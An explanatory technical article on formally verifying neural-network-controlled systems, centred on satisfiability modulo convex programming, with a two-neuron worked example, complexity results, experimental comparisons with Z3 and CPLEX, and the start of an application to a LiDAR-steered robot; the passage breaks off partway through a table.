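# Combining SAT and SMT solving with convex programming to verify neural-network-controlled systems

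## What must be decided when a neural network controls a machine

A neural-network-controlled system is a physical system, such as a drone, car or aircraft, in which a neural network computes the control input at each time step from the system's state or sensor readings. Verifying such a system means either proving that it never enters a state its designers consider unsafe, such as a position inside an obstacle, or finding a case in which it does. Verification draws on control theory, optimisation and formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and circuits. One method, satisfiability modulo convex programming (SMC), uses one kind of solver to search over yes-or-no choices and another to handle continuous quantities such as positions and speeds.

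Yasser Shoukry, an engineer at the University of California, Irvine, and one of the developers of SMC, led a US National Science Foundation project from 2019 to 2024 on decision procedures for such systems. A decision procedure is an algorithm that always ends with a yes or no answer to a precisely stated question. In the project's abstract, on the *CAREER* page of CPS-VO (a website for research on machines that combine computation with physical processes), he writes that AI increasingly controls physical systems such as self-driving cars and drones, but their safety and reliability remain under-studied. He proposes tools that analyse the AI component and the physics together, since neither alone determines whether the machine crashes.

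### The closed loop, and the network on its own

At time t the system has a state x(t), a list of numbers such as position and speed. The network reads the state, or a sensor image of it, and outputs a control input u(t), such as a steering command. The physics then turns the state and the control input into the next state. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, studied a robot that steers by LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances to nearby objects. They write the loop as

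x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t), with u(t) = f(d(x(t))).

The matrices A and B describe how the robot moves, d(x) is the LiDAR image at state x, and f is the network. The new state produces a new image, which goes back into the network, so each output affects the network's later inputs. A trajectory is defined as safe if the robot's position lies outside every obstacle at every time t.

Open-loop verification is the much narrower problem of checking, for f alone, whether inputs in some range always produce outputs in some other range. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state it with a precondition P on the inputs and a postcondition Q on the outputs. The claim to prove is that P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x. A verifier either finds an x that satisfies P but for which f(x) violates Q, or shows that there is none.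 Much of the field's effort has gone into this problem. Researchers have run a yearly competition for network verifiers since 2020, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports on the seventh.

The oldest benchmark is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 neural networks to issue turn advisories. One of its open-loop properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Closed-loop verification checks whether the two aircraft ever come too close. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a road example from the team behind CORA, a tool for both open-loop and closed-loop verification, in which a network drives a car that must keep a safe distance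 over some time horizon.

Proving properties of a neural network does not by itself prove that the aircraft it controls is safe. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved several open-loop properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then analysed the closed loop of networks and aircraft under assumptions that favour safety: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory at once, and an intruder that only flies straight. They still found near mid-air collisions, usually in less than a minute of computing. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn that brought it back. These results are consistent with the earlier proofs because each proved property constrains a single advisory, while a collision results from a sequence of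 advisories combined with the aircraft's motion.

### A running example with two neurons

Most of the methods compared here are for networks of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU is a neuron that outputs max(0, t) for its input t. It has an active phase, in which t is at least 0 and the output is t, and an inactive phase, in which t is below 0 and the output is 0.

Two of these neurons are enough to show what a verifier has to do. Let the state be a single number x between 0 and 3, and let the next state be x' = x + u. The controller has the neurons

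h1 = max(0, x − 1) and h2 = max(0, x − 2),

and it outputs u = −2h1 + 2h2. Suppose that a next state of 1.5 or more is unsafe. The question is whether x' can reach 1.5 from any allowed x.

Two neurons with two phases each give four combinations:

| h1 | h2 | States x | u | x' | x' lies within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 ≤ x < 1 | 0 | x | 0 to 1 |
| active | inactive | 1 ≤ x < 2 | 2 − 2x | 2 − x | 0 to 1 |
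| active | active | 2 ≤ x ≤ 3 | −2 | x − 2 | 0 to 1 |
| inactive | active | none | – | – | – |

No state produces the combination in the last row, because x would have to be both below 1 and at least 2. In the other three rows, x' stays in the interval from 0 to 1, so it cannot reach 1.5. In this example, checking one step also settles every later step, because the controller outputs 0 for any state at or below 1, and the system then stays where it is.

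The example also shows that knowing only the controller's output range can be of little use. The output always lies between −2 and 0. Combined with the fact that x lies between 0 and 3, this implies only that x' lies between −2 and 3, which does not exclude 1.5. The range omits which u belongs to which x. Everett (2021) notes in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that some published methods also ignore this relationship, because they assume the controller could output its extreme values at every state. These methods are conservative, meaning that the proof can fail on a system that is in fact safe.

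### Why the general problem is hard

An activation pattern labels every ReLU in the network as active or inactive. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is an affine function, that is, a linear function plus a constant. Each layer computes h = max(0, Wx + w), with weights W and constants w. For an active neuron, the max has no effect. For an inactive one, it has the same effect as replacing the neuron's row of W and entry of w with zeros. Each layer is therefore affine, and so is a chain of such layers. The pattern holds only where every active neuron has an input of at least 0 and every inactive neuron has an input below 0. These conditions are linear inequalities in x.

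If the physics and the unsafe region are also linear, each pattern leaves one linear problem, which is to determine whether some x satisfies the inequalities and leads to an unsafe next state. Computers solve such problems quickly, but M neurons give up to 2^M patterns. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. Many patterns will be empty, like the last row of the table, but a verifier still has to show that they are. Katz and colleagues observed this blow-up both in theory and in practice. When they gave general solvers each ReLU as a plain either-or, the approach worked only for very small networks.

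A better algorithm probably cannot remove the difficulty in every case. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that every yes answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem with that feature. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

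The proof encodes 3-SAT as a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has the form "a or b or c" and each of a, b and c is a variable or its negation. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 if all are 0, so one ReLU is enough to compute a clause. The sum over n clauses equals n exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them. A fast verifier for ReLU networks could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

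The claim is right, but the original proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) identified and repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. A network's inputs are real numbers, so the construction needs extra neurons that force each input to be (nearly) 0 or 1. The neurons Katz and colleagues used also accept other values; with a tolerance of ε, an input of 2ε passes. Sälzer and Lange replaced them with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also objected to the argument that a yes answer is quick to check. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but had not shown that a suitable input can be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, finding an input is a linear program, and a standard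 theorem about linear programs bounds the number of digits needed.

Their paper also shows that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, but becomes solvable in polynomial time, for any number of inputs, if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. The difficulty therefore comes from the phases of the ReLUs. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and Katz and colleagues found that their solver could often ignore many of the ReLUs in the networks they tested.

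### Solvers for choices and solvers for quantities

A SAT solver takes a formula in true/false variables, joined by "and", "or" and "not", and either finds values that make it true or shows that there are none. In the running example, let a stand for "h1 is active" and b for "h2 is active". Given the formula "a or not b", a SAT solver never returns the empty pattern in the table. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2018), in *SMC*, cite the record of these solvers in industry, where commercial tools for checking chip designs are built on them. But a SAT solver does no arithmetic, so someone has to work out that h2 cannot be active alone and write that into the formula.

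SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers remove part of that burden. An SMT solver joins a SAT solver to a theory solver, which checks whether a set of non-Boolean constraints can hold together. The formula may therefore contain statements such as "x ≥ 2". The SAT solver treats each statement as a true/false variable and picks values, and the theory solver checks whether the selection is consistent as arithmetic. If the selection contains both x ≥ 2 and x < 1, the theory solver reports a conflict and the search continues. This yields a decision procedure for linear arithmetic over the real numbers. Shoukry and colleagues note that the problem is undecidable for nonlinear constraints in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance.

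Convex programming works with continuous variables. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a convex program minimises a bowl-shaped (convex) function over such a set. Linear programs are the simplest case. Checking whether convex constraints can hold together takes time polynomial in the number of constraints and variables. Convex constraints cannot express a choice between alternatives, and even a single ReLU contains one. The points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on its graph but their midpoint, (0, ½), does not, so the graph is not convex. Once the phase is fixed, only a straight piece of the graph remains, which is convex.

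Mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs) represent each neuron's two possible phases with an integer variable that is either 0 or 1. Shoukry and colleagues accept that mixed-integer solvers can be faster when the logical structure is simple, but argue that these solvers become inefficient when it is complex. Their alternative, SMC, uses a SAT solver for the logic and a convex solver for the convex constraints.

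### When to believe the answer

A verification method is sound if it never reports that an unsafe system is safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it can always determine whether a system is safe. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that answers "don't know" to every query is sound. Checking all 2^M patterns is sound and complete for one step of a linear system, but it is far too slow for all but small networks. The crude calculation that put x' between −2 and 3 is sound because it would never pass an unsafe system, but it is incomplete because it could not prove the running example safe.

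A lack of crashes in simulation does not prove that a system is safe. Bak and Tran simulated 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each, for aircraft that were losing vertical separation. The average was 0.07 collisions per batch, so at least 93 batches had none, even though their own method had already found a collision in that setting.

The rival approaches differ mainly in how they treat the phases. In SMC, a SAT solver proposes a complete pattern of phases and a convex solver checks it. Katz and colleagues put the ReLU inside the theory solver, which splits a neuron into its two phases only when it has to. Branch and bound starts from a relaxation, a larger and easier set of possibilities that contains every true one, and splits it into cases when it is too loose to give an answer. Those who compute reachable sets, meaning all the states the system can be in after a given time,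 focus on the closed loop and usually accept approximation. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, makes the standard objection that the errors compound from step to step, so the guarantees cover only a finite horizon. Shoukry has since moved some of his effort to the network itself. In *CAREER*, a poster on the same project, Shoukry (2024) asks whether a special structure or a different activation function would make verification fast, and reports verifying networks with millions of parameters in a few seconds. The dispute is partly about whether exact reasoning over phases is worth the computation once the loop runs for many steps, and partly about whether to work on better solvers or on networks that are easier to verify.

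## A SAT solver proposes and a convex solver checks

Shoukry and colleagues introduced SMC at a conference in 2017 and published a longer account in 2018. Their examples are robot path planning, spacecraft docking and sensors under attack, none of which contains a neural network. But like a ReLU network in a control loop, these problems involve many yes-or-no choices, each of which adds its own constraints on continuous quantities.

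One older way to handle this mixture is to cut the continuous state space into small cells and search them with a purely discrete tool. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Shoukry and colleagues put the practical limit at about five variables. SMC doesn't need cells because its convex solver works directly on the continuous quantities.

The design builds on CALCS, a solver that Nuzzo, Puggelli, Seshia and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli published in 2010. Shoukry and colleagues credit it with pioneering the combination of SAT solving and convex optimisation. CALCS also accepted formulas that negate a convex constraint. Such a negation is usually not convex, so CALCS approximated it conservatively and therefore could not settle every formula. SMC excludes these formulas, which lets it guarantee an answer for all the others, up to a small numerical tolerance.

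### Formulas with no negated convex constraint

A convex constraint is an inequality f(x) ≤ 0 or f(x) < 0, where f is a convex function, or an equation h(x) = 0, where h is affine. A monotone SMC formula is a list of clauses joined by "and". A clause is usually a list of items joined by "or", where each item is a Boolean (true/false) variable, a negated Boolean variable or a convex constraint. A clause can instead restrict how many Boolean variables are true, as in "at most three of these ten are true". The definition does not allow negated convex constraints.

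For example, a convex solver can search the disc x1² + x2² ≤ 1 but not the region outside it, because the disc is convex and the outside region is not.

The ban hardly restricts linear constraints. The negation of x ≤ 1 is x > 1, which is also convex, so a user can write it directly as a separate constraint. The same approach works for obstacles with flat sides. A robot is outside a box if it is beyond at least one of the box's faces, and being beyond a given face is a linear inequality. To keep several robots apart, Shoukry and colleagues require each pair to be at least ε apart in one of the three dimensions, in either direction, which is a choice among six linear inequalities. Their docking example also has a condition that needs this treatment. It keeps the approaching spacecraft at least 100 metres away during the first phase, and as printed it describes the outside of a square, which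 is not convex but can be expressed as a choice among four half-planes. A round obstacle can't be rewritten exactly in this way, so a user would have to enclose it in a polygon.

The running example fits the definition. As before, let a stand for "h1 is active" and b for "h2 is active". The formula then requires

- always: 0 ≤ x ≤ 3, x' = x − 2h1 + 2h2 and x' ≥ 1.5;
- if a: h1 = x − 1 and x ≥ 1; if not a: h1 = 0 and x ≤ 1;
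- if b: h2 = x − 2 and x ≥ 2; if not b: h2 = 0 and x ≤ 2.

The condition "if a, then x ≥ 1" is equivalent to the clause "not a, or x ≥ 1", which negates only the Boolean variable. At x = 1, both phases of h1 satisfy the constraints, but this doesn't affect the result because h1 outputs 0 in either phase. The formula also requires the unsafe outcome x' ≥ 1.5, so any solution would be a counterexample to safety.

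### Why finitely many convex programs are enough

The central theorem in Shoukry and colleagues is that monotone SMC formulas are exactly the formulas one can decide by solving a finite number of convex programs. The proof begins with the Boolean abstraction, a copy of the formula in which a new Boolean variable p_i takes the place of each convex constraint g_i(x) ≤ 0. A SAT solver can work on this copy, since it contains no arithmetic. To keep the connection with the real numbers, one adds an implication for each constraint:

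if p_i is true, then g_i(x) ≤ 0.

The implication requires x to satisfy the constraint only when p_i is true. If p_i is false, x may or may not satisfy it. An equivalence would also require the constraint to fail whenever p_i is false, which would bring back the non-convex sets that the definition excludes.

One direction is enough because no p_i appears negated in the abstraction. Suppose a solver has found truth values and an x that satisfy the abstraction and all the implications. Some constraints may hold at this x even though their p_i is false. Changing each of these p_i to true cannot make any clause false, since the p_i appear only un-negated. Each p_i is then true exactly when its constraint holds, so the original formula is satisfied.

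Once every Boolean variable has a value, the remaining constraints on x are all convex, and finding an x that satisfies them together is a single convex feasibility problem. There are finitely many Boolean assignments, so there are finitely many such problems. The original formula has a solution if and only if at least one of these problems does.

For the converse, suppose a question reduces to whether any of r convex programs is feasible. We can write it as a monotone SMC formula with Boolean variables b_1 to b_r, where exactly one variable is true and each b_j implies the constraints of program j.

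This half of the theorem covers what the formulas can express but doesn't limit their size. Shoukry and colleagues use it to show that every mixed-integer convex feasibility problem is a special case of a monotone SMC formula. But their construction lists a separate convex program for every assignment to the Boolean variables, so m variables can produce 2^m programs. Whether SMC is faster than a mixed-integer solver depends on how many of those programs it has to check.

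### The loop

The algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. Run the SAT solver on the Boolean abstraction. If the abstraction has no satisfying assignment, neither has the original formula, and the algorithm stops.
2. Otherwise, collect the convex constraints whose p_i the SAT solver has made true.
3. Ask the convex solver whether some x satisfies all of them. If so, this x and the truth values together solve the formula, and the algorithm stops.
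4. If not, add a clause to the abstraction that forbids the failed combination, and return to step 1.

Step 3 could be a plain feasibility check, but Shoukry and colleagues use a version that yields more information. Each of the L collected constraints receives a slack variable s_i, which measures how far x may violate it. The convex solver then minimises the total violation:

minimise |s_1| + … + |s_L| over x and s_1, …, s_L, subject to g_i(x) ≤ s_i for i = 1, …, L.

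This sum-of-slacks problem always has a solution, because large enough slacks make any constraint hold. The minimum is zero exactly when the original constraints can all hold at once. Because the solver computes with rounded numbers, in practice it accepts a total below a small tolerance δ, so the guarantee holds only up to δ, a property called delta-completeness.

A positive minimum reliably shows that the constraints conflict because the problem is convex, so every local minimum is also global. An optimiser for general nonlinear problems can stop at a local minimum that is not global and wrongly report a conflict. Shoukry and colleagues raise this objection against ABSOLVER, an earlier tool with a similar loop and a general-purpose optimiser.

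The clause added in step 4 can always be "at least one of the p_i that were true must be false". This prevents the SAT solver from proposing the failed assignment again. The number of assignments is finite, so the loop must end, but in the worst case the number of rounds is exponential in the number of convex constraints.

A mixed-integer solver works in nearly the opposite way. It first lets every 0-or-1 variable take any value from 0 to 1, so its first convex program can contain every variable and constraint of the problem. It then cuts away parts of the continuous space and branches on variables with fractional values. SMC keeps the logic intact and initially ignores the continuous constraints. Each of its convex programs has fixed truth values and contains only the constraints that the current proposal requires. Shoukry and colleagues argue that these programs are usually much smaller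 than those a mixed-integer solver handles, and that the learned clauses prune the discrete search much as cutting planes prune the continuous one.

The loop is also simpler than the one inside most modern SMT solvers. *SAT modulo the theory of linear arithmetic* (Faure, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, 2008) lists the usual refinements. The theory solver checks partial assignments while the SAT solver is still building them, which catches conflicts before the SAT solver works on the remaining variables. After a conflict, the SAT solver goes back to the last consistent point instead of starting over. The theory solver may also deduce from the choices made so far that another constraint must be true or false, so the SAT solver doesn't have to guess. In the published SMC algorithm, the convex solver checks only complete assignments, so the algorithm's efficiency depends heavily on the quality of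 the clauses it learns.

### How to find a short clause

Shorter clauses exclude more assignments. Twenty Boolean variables have about a million possible assignments. A clause containing all 20 variables excludes one of them, while a clause containing only two excludes about a quarter of a million. When a proposal fails, finding the few constraints that caused the failure is therefore worth some effort.

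The ideal explanation of a conflict is an irreducible infeasible set, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but can once any one of them is removed. A simple way to find one is to delete constraints one at a time, putting a constraint back only if the rest no longer conflict without it. This requires solving one convex program per constraint. Testing constraints in groups is faster when the set is small compared with the full list, because the number of programs then grows in proportion to the set's size and only logarithmically with the list's length.

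An irreducible set need not be the smallest one. In the running example, suppose the SAT solver proposes h1 inactive and h2 active. The constraints x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 form an irreducible set of two. Another irreducible set has five members: x ≤ 1, h1 = 0, h2 = x − 2, x' = x − 2h1 + 2h2 and x' ≥ 1.5. The first four give x' = 3x − 4, which is at most −1 and so misses the target, and dropping any one of the five removes the conflict. Deletion can end at either set, depending on the order in which it tries the constraints. Guaranteeing the smallest set can require solving a convex program for every subset of the constraints, and the number of subsets is exponential. In the 2017 version, Shoukry and colleagues stated this exponential bound for finding irreducible sets in general. They corrected this in the 2018 version, where the bound applies only to finding the smallest set.

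The slacks can guide the search with less computation. A constraint with non-zero slack at the optimum belongs to some irreducible set, but the constraints with non-zero slack need not conflict among themselves. For example, if the only constraints are x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2, the smallest total slack is 1. One optimal solution is x = 1, where only x ≥ 2 has non-zero slack. Keeping only the constraints with non-zero slack would leave x ≥ 2, which can be satisfied on its own. Shoukry and colleagues therefore start with the constraint that has the smallest slack and add the others in order of decreasing slack until the convex solver finds a conflict. In this example, the search would find the pair immediately. If the list also contained x ≤ 3, which has slack 0 as well, the search might start from that constraint and return all three, giving a clause that is correct but longer than necessary.

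A still cheaper method exists when the choices form a sequence. In path planning the SAT solver proposes a list of regions for the robot to cross, one per time step. If the robot cannot physically get through the first five regions in time, every plan that begins with those five regions also fails. The task is then to find the longest opening stretch of the plan that the robot can follow. Shoukry and colleagues do this with one convex program, by adding a condition to the sum-of-slacks problem:

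(s̄/δ) · (|s_1| + … + |s_(i−1)|) ≤ |s_i| for i = 2, …, L.

Here s̄ is an upper bound on the total slack that could be needed, which exists as long as x stays in a bounded region. Each slack must be at least s̄/δ times the sum of all earlier ones. An early violation therefore forces the later slacks to be very large, so the optimal solution satisfies the constraints in order for as long as possible. The learned clause includes the constraints up to the first one that fails.

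A drawback is that the slacks can span a very wide range of magnitudes. If s̄/δ is 1,000, a slack six places after the first non-zero one has to be about 10^18 times as large, while double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits. The guarantee that a single program suffices assumes exact arithmetic, so it might not hold in practice for long plans.

The costs compare as follows, where n is the number of constraints in the failed proposal.

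| Clause from | Convex programs needed | Length of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| the whole proposal | 1 | n |
| a smallest irreducible set | exponential in n | the shortest possible |
| any irreducible set | logarithmic in n, linear in the set's size | no removable constraint, but not always the shortest |
| constraints ranked by slack | logarithmic in n, linear in the clause's length | anything up to n |
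| the opening stretch of a sequence | 1 | anything up to n |

The logarithmic entries assume that the solver tests constraints in groups. The last row applies only to formulas with the required ordering. Formulas for path planning have this ordering, but those for finding sensors under attack do not.

### Four rounds on the running example

The table below shows the whole run for two neurons, assuming that the SAT solver makes p_i true only for the constraints that the chosen phases require and happens to try the patterns in the order listed.

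| Round | Proposal | Why no x works | Learned clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both inactive | x' = x and x ≤ 1, so x' ≤ 1 | a or b |
| 2 | h1 active, h2 inactive | x' = 2 − x and x ≥ 1, so x' ≤ 1 | not a, or b |
| 3 | both active | x' = x − 2 and x ≤ 3, so x' ≤ 1 | not a, or not b |
| 4 | h1 inactive, h2 active | x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 | a, or not b |

Strictly speaking, the algorithm learns clauses about the p_i. In round 4 the new clause forbids the variables for x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 from both being true. Since "not a" requires x ≤ 1 and b requires x ≥ 2, the SAT solver can derive "a, or not b" by logic alone. After round 4 every combination of a and b violates some clause, so the SAT solver reports that the abstraction has no satisfying assignment. This proves that x' cannot reach 1.5.

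SMC solves four convex programs whatever the order of the rounds, as many as plain enumeration would, because each clause involves both neurons and excludes only one pattern. SMC cannot derive shorter clauses here because the equation x' = x − 2h1 + 2h2 contains both neurons' outputs. If the phase of either neuron is left open, nothing in the formula limits that neuron's output, and the target becomes reachable.

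The clauses also differ in whether they can be reused for a new target. Suppose the question changes to whether x' can reach 0.5. It can, because x = 0.8 gives 0.8 with both neurons inactive, x = 1.2 gives the same value with only h1 active, and x = 2.8 gives it with both active. All of the clauses from rounds 1 to 3 would now be false. Only "a, or not b" holds for every target, because it comes from a conflict between the two phases themselves. Someone had to write this formula by hand when a SAT solver worked on the example alone, whereas SMC finds it without help, but only after proposing the impossible pattern. If the convex solver had returned the five-constraint set instead of the pair, the clause would have been the same, but its derivation would not have shown that it was safe to keep for a new target.

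### The dispute over big-M

Shoukry and colleagues make a further claim against mixed-integer programming, namely that it cannot express some formulas correctly at all. Their example is "not b, or x < 3". If b is true, x must be below 3, and if b is false, x may be anything. Mixed-integer programs usually express this with a large constant M, in what practitioners call a big-M encoding:

x − 3 < (1 − b) · M.

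With b = 1, the right-hand side is 0 and x must be below 3, as intended. With b = 0, the inequality becomes x < M + 3. The original formula allows b = 0 with x = M + 3, but the encoding excludes this assignment. A larger M raises the bound on x but doesn't remove it, so no single value of M is right for every real x.

The argument is correct for unbounded variables but does not hold once x has a known upper limit. If x never exceeds 10, then M = 8 turns the inequality for b = 0 into x < 11, which excludes no possible value of x. Positions, speeds and thrusts in physical systems have limits, and so does the input to every neuron when the network's input is bounded. Shoukry and colleagues themselves assume a bounded domain for their one-program method of finding clauses. Under that assumption, a valid M exists for every constraint in their formulas, and the encoding is exact.

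The remaining objection to the mixed-integer encoding is that it can be inefficient. A mixed-integer solver starts by letting b take fractional values, and a large M then barely constrains b. For example, x = 7 should force b to be 0. With M = 8, the inequality 4 < (1 − b) · 8 still allows any b below 0.5. With M = 1,000, it allows any b below 0.996, so b can be almost 1 (true) even though x is far outside its limit. Tight bounds on the variables allow a smaller M, which gives the solver a better starting point. For ReLUs and anything else with bounded inputs, the choice between SMC and a mixed-integer encoding therefore depends on which is faster, and only experiments can determine that.

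### What the experiments tested

Shoukry and colleagues built a prototype solver called SATEX. It uses Z3, a general SMT solver from Microsoft, for the SAT part and CPLEX, IBM's commercial optimiser, for the convex part. They compared SATEX with Z3 and CPLEX, each running alone. All runs used a laptop-class processor with 16 GB of memory.

One set of artificial problems combined Boolean clauses from the 2014 SAT competition with randomly generated linear constraints on 100 real variables. Each problem had between 1,000 and 130,000 clauses over at most 4,288 Boolean variables. Below about 15,000 Boolean constraints, CPLEX alone was faster than SATEX. Above that, SATEX was faster, eventually by four to five orders of magnitude, and its lead over Z3 grew to more than one order of magnitude. A second test kept the number of Boolean constraints at 7,000 and increased the number of real variables.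 Z3 reached its ten-minute limit on problems with more than 1,500 real variables. SATEX was about twice as fast as CPLEX when there were relatively few real variables, and the gap narrowed as their number increased.

These tests contain no conflict between convex constraints, because the team chose satisfiable Boolean problems and generated linear constraints that could all hold together. According to the 2017 version, SATEX terminates "after at most one iteration". The SAT solver proposes an assignment, the convex solver accepts it, and the run ends before the algorithm has learned a clause. The difference of four to five orders of magnitude therefore reflects how much better a SAT solver handles a hard Boolean problem than CPLEX does. This supports dividing the work between the two solvers, but the tests don't show that learning from infeasible convex programs works well.

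A further test on nine unsatisfiable problems has the same limitation. The team added 500 real variables and some linear constraints to Boolean problems that were already unsatisfiable, so the SAT solver can find the contradiction without the convex solver. SATEX was two orders of magnitude faster than CPLEX. It was about as fast as Z3, as expected, since it uses Z3 for its SAT solving.

Z3's timeouts may also stem from exact arithmetic, a narrower cause than the general approach of SMT solvers. Monniaux (2009) observed in *On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure* that SMT solvers of the time did linear arithmetic with exact fractions. This is fast when each constraint has few variables and small coefficients, as in typical program verification, but slow when constraints have more variables or larger coefficients. Randomly generated linear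 functions may well be slow to handle this way. SATEX avoids the problem by leaving the arithmetic to CPLEX, which uses rounded arithmetic.

An earlier experiment gives more direct evidence about what happens when the loop runs for many rounds. Faure and colleagues used CPLEX as the theory solver inside Barcelogic, their own SMT solver, and tested it on 501 linear real arithmetic problems from a public benchmark library. They expected CPLEX to be faster because of its decades of industrial development. To keep differences in the search from affecting the comparison, they let their own exact solver guide the search and gave CPLEX the same sequence of queries. CPLEX tended to be slower. They argued that an SMT search produces a long series of small problems, each solvable in a few steps and only slightly different from the last, while CPLEX is designed for large problems that arrive one at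 a time. The artificial tests of SATEX were of the latter kind, with at most one convex program per run. The two results are therefore compatible, and the older one suggests that SATEX's advantage over Z3 could shrink or disappear on linear problems that need thousands of rounds. The older result does not extend to nonlinear convex constraints, which Barcelogic's solver could not handle.

### Problems with real conflicts

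Secure state estimation is a better test of learning. An attacker has corrupted up to k of a system's p sensors, and the task is to recover the system's true state x without knowing which ones. Let b_i stand for "sensor i is under attack", let Y_i be its reading, and let H_i be the matrix that gives the reading an honest sensor would produce. The formula requires that at most k of the b_i are true and that

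if b_i is false, then ‖Y_i − H_i x‖² ≤ υ,

where υ allows for noise. The SAT solver proposes a set of honest sensors, and the convex solver checks whether a single state could explain all their readings. If none can, the learned clause is that at least one sensor in some conflicting group must be under attack. A small group is very valuable here, since it rules out every proposal that trusts all of its members.

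Shoukry and colleagues generated such problems at random. SATEX was up to an order of magnitude faster than CPLEX, and the gap grew with the number of sensors. Z3 timed out on every instance, which the team attributes to its slow handling of quadratic constraints. Using clauses from irreducible sets was often no faster overall than using those from ranked slacks, because finding a shorter clause took as much time as it saved. The 2018 version plots the results for 40 to 200 sensors and the 2017 version for 500 to 4,000, so it is unclear at what size SATEX's advantage appears. The advantage is the same in both versions and far smaller than on the artificial problems.

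In the path-planning experiments, a quadrotor with 14 continuous state variables had to cross a space of one-metre cubes, some of them obstacles. The space was four metres wide and high and between 6 and 15 metres long. The convex solver could reject a route that avoided every obstacle if the quadrotor's limited thrust made it impossible to fly. SATEX with the opening-stretch clauses was faster than CPLEX, and the gap widened with the length of the space. It was also faster than SATEX with clauses from irreducible sets, which take more computation to find but can be shorter. Z3 and dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear functions, exceeded the 15-minute limit.

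The team also compared SMC with two planners that explore by random sampling, the usual approach in robotics. The robot moved in a plane, and its dynamics became harder to control as the number of state variables rose. With four variables, the faster sampling planner took 0.6 seconds and SMC took 3.0. With six, SMC took 4.6 seconds, while the sampling planners took 791 and 3,216. With eight or more variables, both sampling planners exceeded an hour, while SMC needed 76 seconds for 20 variables. This supports the claim that SMC can handle many continuous dimensions, far more than the limit of about five for methods that divide the state space into cells.

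It copes less well with more choices. When several robots have to reach their goals without colliding, each pair adds a set of yes-or-no decisions at every time step. With four state variables per robot, Shoukry and colleagues report these times:

| Robots | Boolean variables | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 117 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 180 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 255 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 342 | 26.4 |
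| 7 | 441 | 142.9 |
| 8 | 552 | 1,229.5 |

From four robots on, each additional robot multiplies the time by between four and nine. With a more demanding task, in which groups of robots must repeatedly meet in certain regions, five robots took 22 minutes and six exceeded the half-hour limit. The artificial problems had up to 4,288 Boolean variables, nearly eight times as many as the eight-robot problem, but the convex solver never had to reject a proposal on them. A ReLU network has one Boolean variable per neuron, and whether a given pattern is possible depends on the arithmetic of the weights. In that respect it resembles the robot problems more than the artificial ones, and each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons even without the aircraft's motion.

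## The method applied to a robot steered by a neural network

Sun and colleagues extended SMC from robot planning to neural networks. In their work, a ReLU network uses LiDAR images to steer a robot across a flat workspace with straight-sided obstacles. They aim to find a set of starting states from which the robot provably never hits an obstacle or the outer wall. Sun (2022), in *Safe Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Systems*, calls this the first framework for formal reasoning about the safety of systems whose network controller processes LiDAR images.

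The 2018 preprint and the 2019 conference paper report the same experiments with the same figures. In the conference paper, Sun and colleagues say they assume a noise-free LiDAR, though they think the method could handle bounded noise. They also warn that they have not analysed rounding errors in the solver.

### Regions in which the sensor is affine

The scanner sends out N beams, evenly spaced around a full circle. It measures the distance r along each beam to the nearest obstacle or wall. For a beam at angle θ, the network receives the pair (r cos θ, r sin θ), so 298 beams give it 596 inputs.

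Over the whole floor, r is not an affine function of the robot's position. When a beam slips past the corner of a box, the reading jumps from the distance of the box to the distance of the wall behind it. But while the beam keeps hitting the same straight edge, the formula is simple. Suppose the edge lies on the line n · z = c, the beam points in direction e, and the robot is at position p. The beam meets the edge at p + r e, so n · (p + r e) = c, and therefore

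r = (c − n · p) / (n · e).

Only p varies here, so r is affine in p. If the scanner could turn, e would vary too and the formula would no longer be affine. Sun and colleagues therefore assume a fixed heading, which suits a quadrotor that holds its yaw angle constant.

The algorithm next divides the floor into regions within which each beam always hits the same edge. A beam switches edges when it passes a corner. From each corner of the obstacles and the workspace, the algorithm therefore draws a line backwards along every beam direction until it hits something. These lines and the obstacle edges form the borders of the regions. A standard sweep algorithm finds where these segments cross by moving a line across the plane and testing only neighbouring segments. For M segments with I crossings, this takes time proportional to (M + I) log M.

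With 12 corners, Sun and colleagues report:

| Beams | Regions | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 137 | 0.03 |
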